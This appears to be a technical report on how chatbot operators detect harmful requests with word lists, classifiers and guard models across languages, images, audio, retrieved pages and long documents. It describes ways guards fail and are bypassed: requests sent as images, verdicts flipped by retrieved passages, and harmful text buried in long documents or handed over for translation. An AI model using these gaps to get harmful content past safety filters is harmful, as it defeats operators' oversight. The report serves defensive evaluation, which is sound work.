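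These results may not carry over to other sensitive requests. Guard models are designed to classify chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to separate hate speech from text that resembles it. An AUC of 0.87 for hate speech in English does not show how well PolyGuard would detect questions about overdoses. The test cases also come from templates, with only about 20 per language for the hateful cases, so differences of a few points between languages may be due to chance. Some biases probably inflate the scores. The English test has been public since 2021 and may be in the systems' training data. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, and results for Javanese or Tagalog could easily be worse.

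The authors also have a commercial interest. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding co-founded the company and Kingston advises it. Tuteliq gains if readers believe that existing systems judge vocabulary and that a better system would judge behaviour. The paper tests only the first claim, using public data and no Tuteliq product, and its code and outputs are available for others to check.

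The argument for judging behaviour still has some appeal. The paper's example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but innocent when it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise. No detector, however large, can distinguish the two cases without information about who is writing and what came before.

### Matching the detector to the rule

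An operator can use different detectors for different rules in its policy. A trained classifier suits a rule that rarely changes and for which the operator has many labelled examples. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it works from a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.79 for the larger model on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts. Islam and Surdeanu list 0.82 for a classifier less than a hundredth of that model's size, trained on ToxicChat's own data. The two tests may not have used the same version of the benchmark, and a classifier has an advantage on data like its training data. An operator gets the same advantage by training a classifier on its own users' messages.

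A guard model that takes a written policy is better for a rule that is new, changes often or has few examples. The health assistant's overdose rule probably fits this description at launch. The policy can specify that a question about the maximum dose for a child is routine, while one about how many tablets would be dangerous needs a careful answer. A word list containing "tablets" and "dose" would match both questions.

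Long policies remain difficult for these models. OpenAI ran a test that supplied several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time, and OpenAI's internal version was correct 52.2% of the time. Splitting a long policy into separate checks may help, but it takes more computation.

OpenAI tested these models' multilingual performance on exam questions in a chat, with no policy to apply. The larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba when it reasoned longest. Classification probably declines too, but these scores don't measure by how much. An operator with Yoruba speakers should have some of them write test messages and compare several detectors on those.

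Smaller detectors are faster and cheaper to run. On an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, Islam and Surdeanu's classifiers took 8 to 15 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 58 milliseconds for two guard models with one and two billion parameters. A user wouldn't notice the difference, but a million requests a day, processed one at a time, would take two to four hours of chip time with the classifiers and 16 with the guard models. A guard model that writes out its reasoning needs even more. OpenAI uses fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm and sends only that to its reasoning model, yet in some launches safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power.

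Operators who depend on a hosted detector should also check how long it will be available. Perspective API, which scores toxicity for publishers and platforms, will close after December 31, 2026, and won't offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A replacement will score messages differently, so operators will have to set new thresholds for every language.

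### What word lists are still good for

A word list works well when a rule targets a specific string. Suppose a drug company's assistant must not discuss an unreleased medicine with the internal code ZK-4471. The code has no harmless second meaning and looks the same in Spanish and English messages. It probably wasn't in a classifier's training data, but a word list can block it minutes after someone adds it. Word lists also work well for the names of confidential projects and recalled products.

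Patterns extend word lists to strings with a fixed format, such as card numbers and email addresses. The guardrail in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, uses a fast keyword and pattern filter for slurs, personal data and other banned expressions. Three classifiers trained on Polish text handle harmful, erotic and aggressive content. Arabic and Hindi speakers sometimes type numbers in the digits of their own script, so the filter should convert all digits to one form before matching.

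Most messages that contain names of medicines are harmless, so on the health assistant a match should lead to a closer check instead of a refusal. IFTAS, an organisation that supports online moderators, likewise suggests using lists to flag content for human review or to hold certain usernames until somebody approves them. The health assistant's list would need both "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", which are names for the same drug, along with common brand names and the spellings in every script its users write in.

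IFTAS also warns about unintended matches inside longer words. A crude filter can censor the first three letters of "assistance", for example. Matching only whole words prevents this in languages that put spaces between words. Mandarin has no such spaces, so Sabadin and colleagues had to search for list entries anywhere in the text. An operator with a Mandarin list should test it on a large sample of ordinary messages before using it to block any.

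A list can also serve as a quick first screen, as long as only a match decides the outcome. If a message contains ZK-4471, the application can refuse at once without running the other detectors. If nothing matches, the message should go on to a classifier or guard model, since a list can miss harmful text, as HurtLex did with every hateful statement in Arabic.

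## Extending detection to other languages

Most of the labelled examples for training classifiers and guard models are in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of safety in other languages. Chinese appeared 22 times in the studies' datasets and Tagalog only once. Developers therefore usually start from English data. Some systems translate every message into English and classify the translation. Others train a detector on translated examples and run it on the original message.

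### Translating each message before classifying it

An operator that already has a good English classifier can put a translator in front of it. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) does this for 132 languages. One component detects the language, another translates anything that isn't English, and a 3-billion-parameter guard model then writes a few sentences of reasoning and a verdict.

Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models had seen little harmful text in training and would handle it badly, so they trained their own. They used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 chatbot answers, many of them harmful, into 132 languages, and drew their training data from the resulting 5 million pairs of texts.

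On 500 English test texts, the guard model missed about 4% of the harmful ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. On translations of the same texts, the whole system missed 35% and flagged 23%. The guard model was the same in both tests, so the extra errors came from the steps before it. Accuracy was also low in some high-resource languages, at 70% in French and 71% in Spanish, compared with 85% in Hindi. Llama Guard 3, which processes French and Spanish directly, reached 87% and 81%. The researchers traced several of the low scores to specific translation failures and call the system a proof of concept. The system would probably do much better with a stronger translator.

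*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a translation error changing a classifier's verdict. An English classifier labels "How do I pick a lock?" unsafe. When the question is translated into Hindi and back, it becomes "How do I open the lock?", which the same classifier labels safe. Translation into French and back preserves the word "pick", and the label remains unsafe.

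The health assistant could have a similar problem with Tagalog, in which people "drink" tablets. A literal translation of the user's question would be "How many of these can I drink at once?", which sounds like a question about beverages. The classifier never receives the original, so it can't recover a meaning that the translator lost. If the translator preserves the dangerous meaning in 70% of harmful messages, a classifier that catches 96% of harmful English messages will catch about 67%, plus a few of the mistranslated ones by chance. A glossary of the terms that the policy depends on, such as words for doses and medicines, can prevent some of these errors.

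Language models used as translators can also refuse to translate harmful text. The classifier would then judge the harmless-looking refusal instead of the original text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model for 46 languages, describes a Swahili refusal that entered the training data labeled as harmless. The developers now compare every translation with 16 standard refusals in several languages and discard close matches. An application that translates live messages could use the same check and treat a refusal as a failed translation.

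Translation adds a delay to every non-English message, and an outside translation service receives whatever users write. In return, the operator can maintain one policy and one classifier for all languages, and reviewers who read only English can examine the flagged messages.

### Training on translated examples

A guard model that reads the original message doesn't need a translator when it runs, but its developers usually need one to create the training data. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine-translated from an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots.

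Each translated example kept the safety label of its English original. To check whether this was reasonable, Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 examples per language. Translation quality averaged 81 out of 100. The majority verdicts on the English and translated versions agreed at 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Individual raters agreed with one another at only 0.46. In this sample, disagreement about what counts as harmful probably caused more error than the translations did.

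The team also released a benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, with 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in the same 17 languages. The 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard detected harmful prompts with an F1 of 0.87 and the 0.5-billion version with 0.84, compared with 0.68 for Llama Guard 3. But PolyGuard had an advantage because most of its training data and the benchmark were translated from the same English collection. When the researchers trained the larger version only on the real conversations, its average score on PolyGuardPrompts fell from 0.84 to 0.65, while its scores on other benchmarks barely changed. On XSafety, a benchmark from another team, the fully trained model scored 0.72 in English but 0.35 in other languages.

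The choice of base model also matters. Shan and Yang (2025) built SEALGuard on SeaLLM, a language model trained on Southeast Asian text. They used Google Translate to translate English prompts into nine languages, including Tagalog, Burmese and Khmer, then trained the model on 14,800 prompts across all ten languages, using two consumer graphics cards. On the team's own test, SEALGuard had an F1 of 0.98 and missed 2.8% of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 missed about half. SeaLLM caught only 15% before the extra training, so training on the languages alone was not enough.

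This test was probably easy, though. All the harmless prompts came from a collection of everyday instructions and the harmful ones from safety datasets, so a model could score well by learning to tell these sources apart. The health assistant has to distinguish a routine question about a child's dose from one about a dangerous dose, which is much harder.

Poor translations can also damage the training data, and automatic checks are least reliable in the languages where they are most needed. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports repetitive, unusable text in more than a quarter of one provider's Yoruba translations. In an Amharic trial, a model checking translations of harmful prompts rejected 29 out of 30, although manual review found them accurate. This check was turned off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

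It's unclear how much such filtering helps. Joshi and colleagues translate each example back into English and discard it if its safety label changes, as in the lock example. This filter and a check of translation quality together raised their model's average F1 from 0.83 to 0.84. Kumar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from removing low-quality translations.

Some guard models cover far more languages. Qwen3Guard's developers list 119 languages and dialects, including Arabic, but the model did little better than chance in Arabic in Sabadin and colleagues' test.

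### Why harmless examples need translating too

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a first attempt to extend the model's training data beyond English by translating only the harmful examples. Every Chinese text in that data was therefore harmful, and the model learned to predict the label from the script alone. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

The developers fixed this by translating harmless examples as well. For each narrow type of harmful request, they created a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary. A request for help with arson, for example, has a counterpart about fire investigation. They translated both into every language, so that the model can't predict the label from the script or the topic and has to learn to recognize what the user wants.

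In one early build, harmless translations made up about 66% of the data, which caused the model to miss more harmful requests in English. The released version limits how much data each language contributes. The paper reports roughly one harmful example for each harmless one, but its counts show about five harmless translations for every two harmful ones. An exact balance may therefore matter less than having plenty of both kinds in every language.

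The table shows the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate, in percent, for the two released sizes of the model.

| Language group | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 / 0.3 | 16.1 / 0.3 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2 / 1.0 | 12.7 / 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 / 1.4 | 17.6 / 1.9 |
| Arabic-script languages | 22.9 / 2.0 | 17.8 / 2.6 |
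| Indic languages | 68.5 / 5.8 | 60.7 / 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7 / 8.7 | 52.6 / 12.0 |

The paper's text compares these rates with a 4.3% English false-alarm rate from a different set of English benchmarks. When the rates are compared with the English row here instead, the fix seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script. It clearly hasn't worked for the last two groups, where the smaller model flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts.

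The Indic and Southeast Asian rows may each cover only one language. The paper's overall scores match an average over the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, which include only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If the table uses that benchmark, it has no results for Tagalog or Bengali, even though the training data included both.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the high rates to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. That can't be the whole explanation, because harmful examples made up even less of the data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for Arabic-script languages (27.7%). Until the cause is clearer, an operator whose users speak Hindi or Thai should test the model on a few hundred of their ordinary messages before letting it block anything.

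### Training on a few languages and relying on transfer

Translating training data into a hundred languages is expensive, and the translations are worst for the languages with the least text. Developers can instead train on a few languages and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to others. This is possible because a multilingual encoder maps sentences with similar meanings to similar vectors, even when the sentences are in different languages.

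Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, used this approach to build a classifier for 100 languages. They started from XLM-R, an encoder that had already learned from ordinary text in all of them, and proceeded as follows:

1. They translated one set of prompts into all 100 languages and averaged the encoder's numbers for each language.
2. They sorted the languages into eight clusters with similar averages.
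3. They picked one or two languages with plenty of resources from each cluster, 13 in all, including English, Hindi, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.
4. They translated 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 and trained the classifier on everything together.

They then tested the classifier on 11 low-resource languages that it hadn't been trained on. The larger version had an average F1 of 0.85 across them, compared with 0.86 in English. Icelandic was lowest at 0.83, and Javanese matched English.

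These averages are inflated because three of the six benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because it pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. Flagging everything there gives an F1 of 0.67. The larger CREST model scored 0.78 in English, 0.75 in Javanese, 0.71 in Hausa and 0.69 in Thai, so in Thai it did only slightly better than flagging everything.

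The evidence for transfer itself is stronger. Bansal and Mishra trained one model only on Hindi and another only on Chinese. On six Indic languages, the Hindi model averaged 0.86 and the Chinese model 0.83. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese model was ahead by less than 0.01. A model trained on both languages beat the single-language models in both groups.

Training directly on a low-resource language brought little or no benefit. On Sindhi, a model trained in that language scored 0.856, while the Hindi-trained model scored 0.861. On Assamese, direct training raised the score by less than 0.01. The training examples in both languages were machine translations, so good examples written by native speakers might have helped more.

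To find out how many training languages are enough, Joshi and colleagues trained models on 2 to 12 languages and tested each model on 17. On PolyGuardPrompts, F1 for prompts was 0.71 with two training languages, 0.79 with four and still 0.79 with twelve. The 17 test languages included the training languages, so the average for unseen languages was probably somewhat lower.

CREST's main advantage is its small size. The larger version has about 0.56 billion parameters, and its developers report that it runs more than ten times faster than large guard models. The smaller version, which has half as many parameters, is publicly available and could run on a phone. CREST's main weakness is text that wasn't machine-translated. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark of cultural harms made up of such text, the larger version scored 0.57 and the smaller one 0.69, while the larger PolyGuard scored 0.76.

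### Adapting examples to a region

Even a perfect translation can be a poor training example. "How can I get a fake Social Security card to get a job?" makes sense in Hindi, but few people in India would ask it. Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA adapted such examples before translating them. In their Indian version, the user wants a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document, to get a SIM card.

A language model first picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, about a quarter of the English dataset. Another model rewrote these for each target region, and a panel of four models checked that the safety label still applied. Translation and filtering produced 386,661 examples in nine languages, which were used to train Nemotron Safety Guard v3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model.

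The team's older English-only guard model had an average F1 of 0.642 across several multilingual benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from training on plain translations, which raised the score to 0.817. Cultural adaptation raised it to 0.828, and adding artificial examples of users trying to trick the model, then filtering, raised it to 0.842.

The benefit of adaptation may be larger in real use, because most of the benchmarks contain few questions about local matters. But even on the team's own test, which includes adapted examples, the F1 for prompts rose only from 0.848 to 0.856. The adaptations were also fairly shallow. GPT-4o rated them 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the rewriting model sometimes returned the text unchanged. Because the rewriting model worked on the English text, it couldn't add local slang or wordplay.

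The rules may need adapting to each region as well as the examples. Nemotron Safety Guard uses the same harm categories for every region, but Krasnodębska and colleagues found that people from different cultures can disagree about whether a political or religious text is harmful. Laws also differ, so a medicine that needs a prescription in one country may be sold without one in another. An operator wouldn't learn this by translating an American dataset. Operators should ask local staff or advisers which rules need to change, and have them write examples for those rules.

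### Mixed and romanised text

Guard models usually do somewhat worse on code-switched messages than on English ones, but the size of the drop varies widely. Kumar and colleagues tested several models on harmful prompts that mix languages. F1 fell from 0.94 in English to 0.89 for the larger PolyGuard, and from 0.91 to 0.50 for MD-Judge, which was trained mainly on English. Llama Guard 3 stayed at 0.80. On another dataset, PolyGuard scored 0.88 in English, 0.85 on mixed text and 0.83 on full translations. It probably did better on mixed text than on translations because the remaining English words helped.

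A translate-first system has to work out which parts of a message are in which language. X-Guard translates the parts one at a time. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested it on 100 prompts that combined questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, and it was 83% accurate, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Each question was entirely in one language, but people who mix Hindi and English often switch several times within a sentence, so their messages can't be split cleanly into parts to translate separately. For such messages, it's safer to use a translator that accepts mixed text and also run a multilingual guard model on the original.

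Romanised text is harder to cover because developers often leave it out of the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* instructed its translation model to write Hindi only in Devanagari, and acknowledges that its guard only partly covers mixtures such as Hindi-English and Tagalog-English.

An operator can convert romanised messages into the language's usual script and run the guard model on both versions. The operator can also train the model on romanised copies of existing examples, with several spellings of common words. These copies should include harmless examples, or the model may learn to associate romanised Hindi with harm, as HaloGuard did with Chinese script. Automatic conversion produces more consistent spelling than people do, so the operator should test either method on messages from real users.

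### The language of the policy

An operator whose guard model reads a written policy also has to choose the policy's language. SEALGuard keeps its instructions and harm categories in English whatever language the user writes in. Shan and Yang's results suggest that this can work after suitable training. Without that training, SeaLLM missed 85% of the harmful prompts when given the same English instructions.

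One English policy is easier to maintain than ten translations that may become inconsistent. A rule that depends on local terms, such as the names of benefits, documents or medicines, should include those terms in the users' language. If the operator translates the whole policy, it should run the same messages through both versions. When a message gets different verdicts, the cause will often be a sentence whose meaning changed in translation.

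### Choosing a method

The published scores don't show which guard model is best, because the models' developers ran most of the comparisons. On PolyGuardPrompts, Joshi and colleagues measured a prompt F1 of 0.85 for the larger PolyGuard and 0.79 for Nemotron Safety Guard. On their own benchmark, Nemotron was slightly ahead on prompts and well ahead on answers. It also led by 0.01 to 0.05 on four benchmarks from other teams.

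Even scores on the same benchmark can differ between papers. On XSafety, PolyGuard scored about 0.35 outside English when its developers, Kumar and colleagues, tested it, and 0.65 when Joshi and colleagues tested it in nine languages. The two teams covered different languages, and Kumar and colleagues had to use other guard models to create safety labels for the benchmark. Comparing guard models on messages from the operator's own users is a better guide than these published scores.

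The health assistant could reasonably use two methods together for Tagalog. None of these guard models was trained on the operator's overdose rule, so the assistant could translate each message and apply the English policy to the translation. A multilingual guard model could check the original message for more general harms. If either method flags a message, the assistant should send it to a closer check instead of refusing outright.

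| Method | When to choose it | Cost and delay | Typical error | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify in English | The operator has its own rules and a good translator for the language | One translation before each verdict | The translation softens or garbles the request | Add a glossary and check the original too |
| Guard model trained on translated examples (PolyGuard, HaloGuard 1.0, SEALGuard) | Many users write in a language from the training data | 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, no translator at run time | Very high false-alarm or miss rates in some languages | Train on harmful and harmless examples in each language |
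| Classifier trained on a few languages (CREST) | The language has little training data, or the filter must run on a small device | About 0.3 to 0.6 billion parameters, very fast | Flags harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Send flagged messages to a larger guard model |
| Guard model trained on regionally adapted examples (Nemotron Safety Guard v3) | Requests often involve local documents or institutions | 8 billion parameters, plus the work of adapting examples for any new region | Misses slang and harms outside its fixed categories | Add rules and examples written by local people |

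## Extending detection to images, documents and retrieved text

A filter that reads only text can't check a request sent as an image. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by sending 100 plainly worded harmful requests from a public benchmark to a guarded model twice, once as text and once as an image of the same words. They did the same with 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless ones that are easy to mistake for harmful. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 read only text, while the multimodal GuardReasoner-VL also reads images. The table shows how many of each 100 requests the guards blocked, first as text and then as images.

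| Guard | Harmful | Ordinary harmless | Easily mistaken harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 / 0 | 13 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (multimodal) | 99 / 99 | 14 / 11 | 76 / 81 |

The text-only guards passed every harmful image and all 200 harmless ones because the software drops the image before it calls them. A lower threshold or more training data would therefore not help. The operator has to either use a guard that reads images or convert the image into text.

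How much harm such a gap causes depends on the model behind the guard. Without a guard, Pixtral, an open model that answers many of these requests, gave harmful answers to 60% of the harmful images. The multimodal guard cut this to 2%, while the text-only guards left it almost unchanged, at 59% and 61%.

The multimodal guard also blocked 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless images, all of which the text-only guards had let through. An operator who closes the gap this way should expect some complaints about harmless images that used to get through. The false alarms depended far more on how dangerous a request sounded than on whether it came as text or an image. All the images were clean pictures of text, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guard would handle a blurry photograph of a Tagalog label.

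### Guards that read images directly

A multimodal guard uses a vision encoder to turn an image into numbers, which it processes together with the text. This lets it use the picture as well as any words in it, though it is often weaker at handling the picture.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared several of these guards. On a set of images with no text request, the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL had an F1 of 0.71, and Na's own ResponseGuard had 0.66. Llama Guard 3 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, scored about 0.005, so it would have given almost no protection on that test. It was built for conversations about images, and images alone may be unlike its training data.

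GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before each verdict, while ResponseGuard gives a score in a single pass and is about 150 times faster. On text requests, their average scores differed by less than 0.01. GuardReasoner-VL's lead came mostly from the two image-only sets, where it scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher. Na doubts that the reasoning explains this lead, because the model's attention to the image was very low when it produced its verdict. Na suspects that both guards are limited by their vision encoders, which were kept fixed while the rest of each model was trained to detect harm. An operator could run ResponseGuard on everything and use GuardReasoner-VL only for messages with images.

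Some newer guards accept text, images, video and audio. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a family of guards that take any combination of these and explain each verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers the same four. Its 7-billion-parameter version was better at spotting harmful answers to text and image prompts than a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters, so the extra channels don't seem to have reduced its performance much. Using one guard for all channels leaves fewer gaps between filters, but the operator still has to test each channel separately.

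### Converting images and speech to text

The alternative is to extract the words from an image with text recognition (OCR) and send them to a text guard. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but their images contained plainly printed text, so accurate recognition would have given the text-only guards the same words they blocked 100 and 81 times out of 100.

This approach suits an operator who already has a good text filter with its own rules, like the health assistant's rule about overdoses. The extracted text will still be in Tagalog, so it needs the same translation or multilingual guard as a typed message. Recognition errors can also make a routine question look dangerous, for example if the software drops a decimal point and turns 0.5 mg into 5 mg. For small print and numbers, the assistant can ask the user to confirm what it read.

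OCR extracts only the text in an image, so a photograph of twenty loose tablets in someone's hand would produce an empty result. The application shouldn't take that to mean the image is safe. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on moderating content for children, points out that ordinary image classifiers can't detect a threat written inside a picture. It quotes the developers of ShieldGemma 2, Google's image filter, as saying that their detector isn't meant to cover harm that arises from combining a harmless picture with the words inside it. An operator without a multimodal guard should therefore run both OCR and an image classifier.

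Speech presents a similar choice. A transcript keeps the words but loses the voice and any other sounds. "How many of these can I take?" calls for a different response if the speaker is sobbing or sounds like a young child.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a guard with two parts that can run at the same time. The first transcribes the recording and scores the transcript for risks such as fraud or sexual content. The second scores the sound itself for cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice, gunfire or a scream. Rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a recording only if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content both exceed their thresholds. The operator can change these rules without retraining either part.

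The team tested AudioGuard on more than 10,000 of the team's own recordings and on four outside benchmarks. A verdict counted as correct only if it labeled both the sound and the content correctly. AudioGuard averaged 87.1%, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio, two general models that the team prompted to act as guards. Most of the lead came from the team's own recordings. On the speech recordings in that set, AudioGuard scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%, largely because Gemini 3 often failed to identify the kind of voice. On the outside benchmarks, AudioGuard beat the better of the two general models by only 1 to 6 points.

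Some of these figures are inconsistent. On one set, AudioGuard reportedly got both labels right for 89.0% of recordings but the sound label right for only 79.0%, which is impossible. The results are also accuracies, so they don't separate misses from false alarms. The case for checking the sound is convincing where a rule depends on it, since a transcript omits sounds such as screams, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

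Speech transcripts contain errors that ordinary text doesn't. To prepare the text classifier for them, Kang and colleagues converted some of its training text to synthetic speech and transcribed it again, which they found made the classifier more reliable. Training it only on English also improved its F1 in all 17 languages they tested, but they made the non-English recordings with machine translation and synthetic voices. Real callers with regional accents and background noise would be harder to transcribe, so operators should test with recordings of real users.

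Transcribing first also takes time. AudioGuard needed about 1.4 seconds per recording. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a faster design that attaches a small classifier to the part of Whisper that analyses the sound, so it can classify a recording without waiting for the transcript. The paper reports verdicts in 45 to 120 milliseconds.

The health assistant's developers could start by sending every transcript to its text filter. They should add an audio detector only if the assistant's policy has a rule that needs one, such as taking extra care when a child seems to be asking. Guesses about age based on voice will sometimes be wrong, and they raise privacy questions that a transcript alone doesn't.

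### Retrieved pages can change a verdict

Web pages and most documents already contain text, so a text guard can process them, but the extra text can change its verdicts. She and colleagues tested guards with added Wikipedia passages and found that the share of verdicts on harmful queries that flipped ranged from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. A single passage caused many of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few more. Random passages on unrelated subjects also caused flips.

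She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries. About 14% of the verdicts on these queries flipped, but only a third of the flips were for the worse, compared with 72% for harmful queries. The passages seem to make guards more likely to judge a query safe, which corrects some false alarms but also makes guards miss some harmful queries. The researchers also checked by hand 150 flipped verdicts on answers to harmful queries, and found that 64% had changed for the worse.

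Checking the query by itself too helps only if it looks harmful out of context, and "Summarise this" never does.

### Judging an instruction with the content it refers to

A guard that reads only the request "Summarise this" cannot distinguish a recipe from instructions for making a weapon. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired harmful requests with real web pages on the same subjects and ran Llama Guard 3 on the request, the page or both for 577 pairs. They then kept the pages and replaced every request with a neutral one to summarise the page. As a control, they used 488 pairs of trivia questions and harmless pages. The table shows the percentage flagged.

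| Pair | Request alone | Page alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request and related page | 97.1 | 45.6 | 86.1 |
| Request to summarise the same page | 0 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| Trivia question and harmless page | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The guard did best on harmful requests when it saw them without the page. With neutral requests, only the page could contain anything to detect, and adding the request made the guard less likely to flag it. Joining the two texts and asking for one verdict therefore works poorly, at least with this guard.

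About half of the pages argued against the harmful activity. Letting these pass was not necessarily a mistake, because a summary of a warning is usually fine. The other half gave direct help with the activity. The guard flagged 53.7% of those when given the page alone and 42.2% when also given the request to summarise.

It is better to run all three checks and act if any of them flags something. On these pairs, that would catch at least 97.1% of the harmful requests and at least 45.6% of the pages paired with neutral requests, while flagging 0.4% of the harmless pairs. But the page check also flagged 37.0% of the pages that argue against harm, so on the health assistant it might flag a poison centre's advice about overdoses. A flagged page should therefore get a closer check instead of causing a refusal. Many pages that directly help with harm would still pass, so the assistant also needs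 a filter on its answers.

A retrieved page can make a model's answers more harmful even when the page itself is harmless. Nawal and colleagues rated the harmfulness of eight open models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.80 without a page and 2.25 when the model first fetched a page that argued against the activity. The harmful details were often missing from the page, so the models must have supplied them from their own knowledge. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average was 1.72, so the subject of the page seems to matter more than its message. In GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude, the effect was less than 0.1 points.

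Even a perfect page filter wouldn't prevent this, since there is nothing wrong with the page. The simplest remedy is to check the request before fetching anything. Fetching the page in an earlier turn, before the model sees the harmful request, also helped, lowering the average across all kinds of related pages from 2.66 to 2.44.

Users can supply the harmful text themselves. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts along with everyday tasks such as translating, polishing or summarising them. On average, 51.2% of the translations and 40.0% of the summaries were harmful. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both now have successors.

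It's debatable how many of these answers were failures. A moderator may need to translate a threat to report it, while someone else may want the same translation to send it. The operator's policy should therefore specify which tasks users may do with harmful material, and a guard needs both the task and the material to apply that policy. Asking the model to check the text for safety before translating it can also help. When Chu and colleagues did this with six models, the rate of harmful translations for 94 hateful texts fell below 5% for five of them and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

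In other cases, such as the question about the photographed tablets, the instruction and the content are harmful only when combined. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark of harmless texts and harmless images that can lead to unsafe answers when paired, and *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) includes a category of such pairs.

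Separate checks can't detect this kind of harm, so the combined check is worth keeping despite its poor results on web pages. Detection remains difficult, though. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, reports persistent trouble with harm that emerges only across channels and with harmful material surrounded by harmless material. For the health assistant, a guard model that takes a written policy may do better than one with fixed categories. The policy can require the model to work out what a full answer would contain, given both the question and the label, and to judge that answer.

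### Checking long documents in segments

A harmful passage is easier to miss in a long document than on its own. Chu and colleagues measured this by testing each of the 94 hateful texts alone and then within a longer document made up mostly of ordinary news. A guard checked the input before GPT-5.2 translated it. The guard read each long document either whole or in segments of up to 300 words. The table shows the percentage of cases that still ended in a harmful translation.

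| Guard | Text by itself | Long document, checked whole | Long document, checked in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3 | 89.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 95.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 75.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Checking documents in segments improved detection for every guard and nearly solved the problem for Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's Moderation API did well even on whole documents, but the researchers had used the same API to decide which texts were harmful enough to include, so it was bound to recognise them. The test also covered only hateful texts and one task. *LongGuard* (2026) supports the general result, since splitting long inputs restored detection across five benchmarks, though it required more computation.

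The segments should overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses windows of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), each starting 512 tokens after the previous one, and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. Any passage of up to 512 tokens appears complete in at least one window. A document of 10,240 tokens needs 19 windows, compared with 10 without overlap. Starting the windows further apart reduces their number but also shortens the longest passage that is certain to fit in one window.

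False alarms also add up across windows. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it will flag about 17% of harmless documents with 19 windows. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because neighbouring windows share half their text and will often get the same verdict. Chu and colleagues didn't report false alarms for their segments, so operators should measure the false alarm rate on ordinary documents before they block anything. Sending only the flagged windows to a stronger guard would remove many false alarms and take little extra compute, since each window is short.

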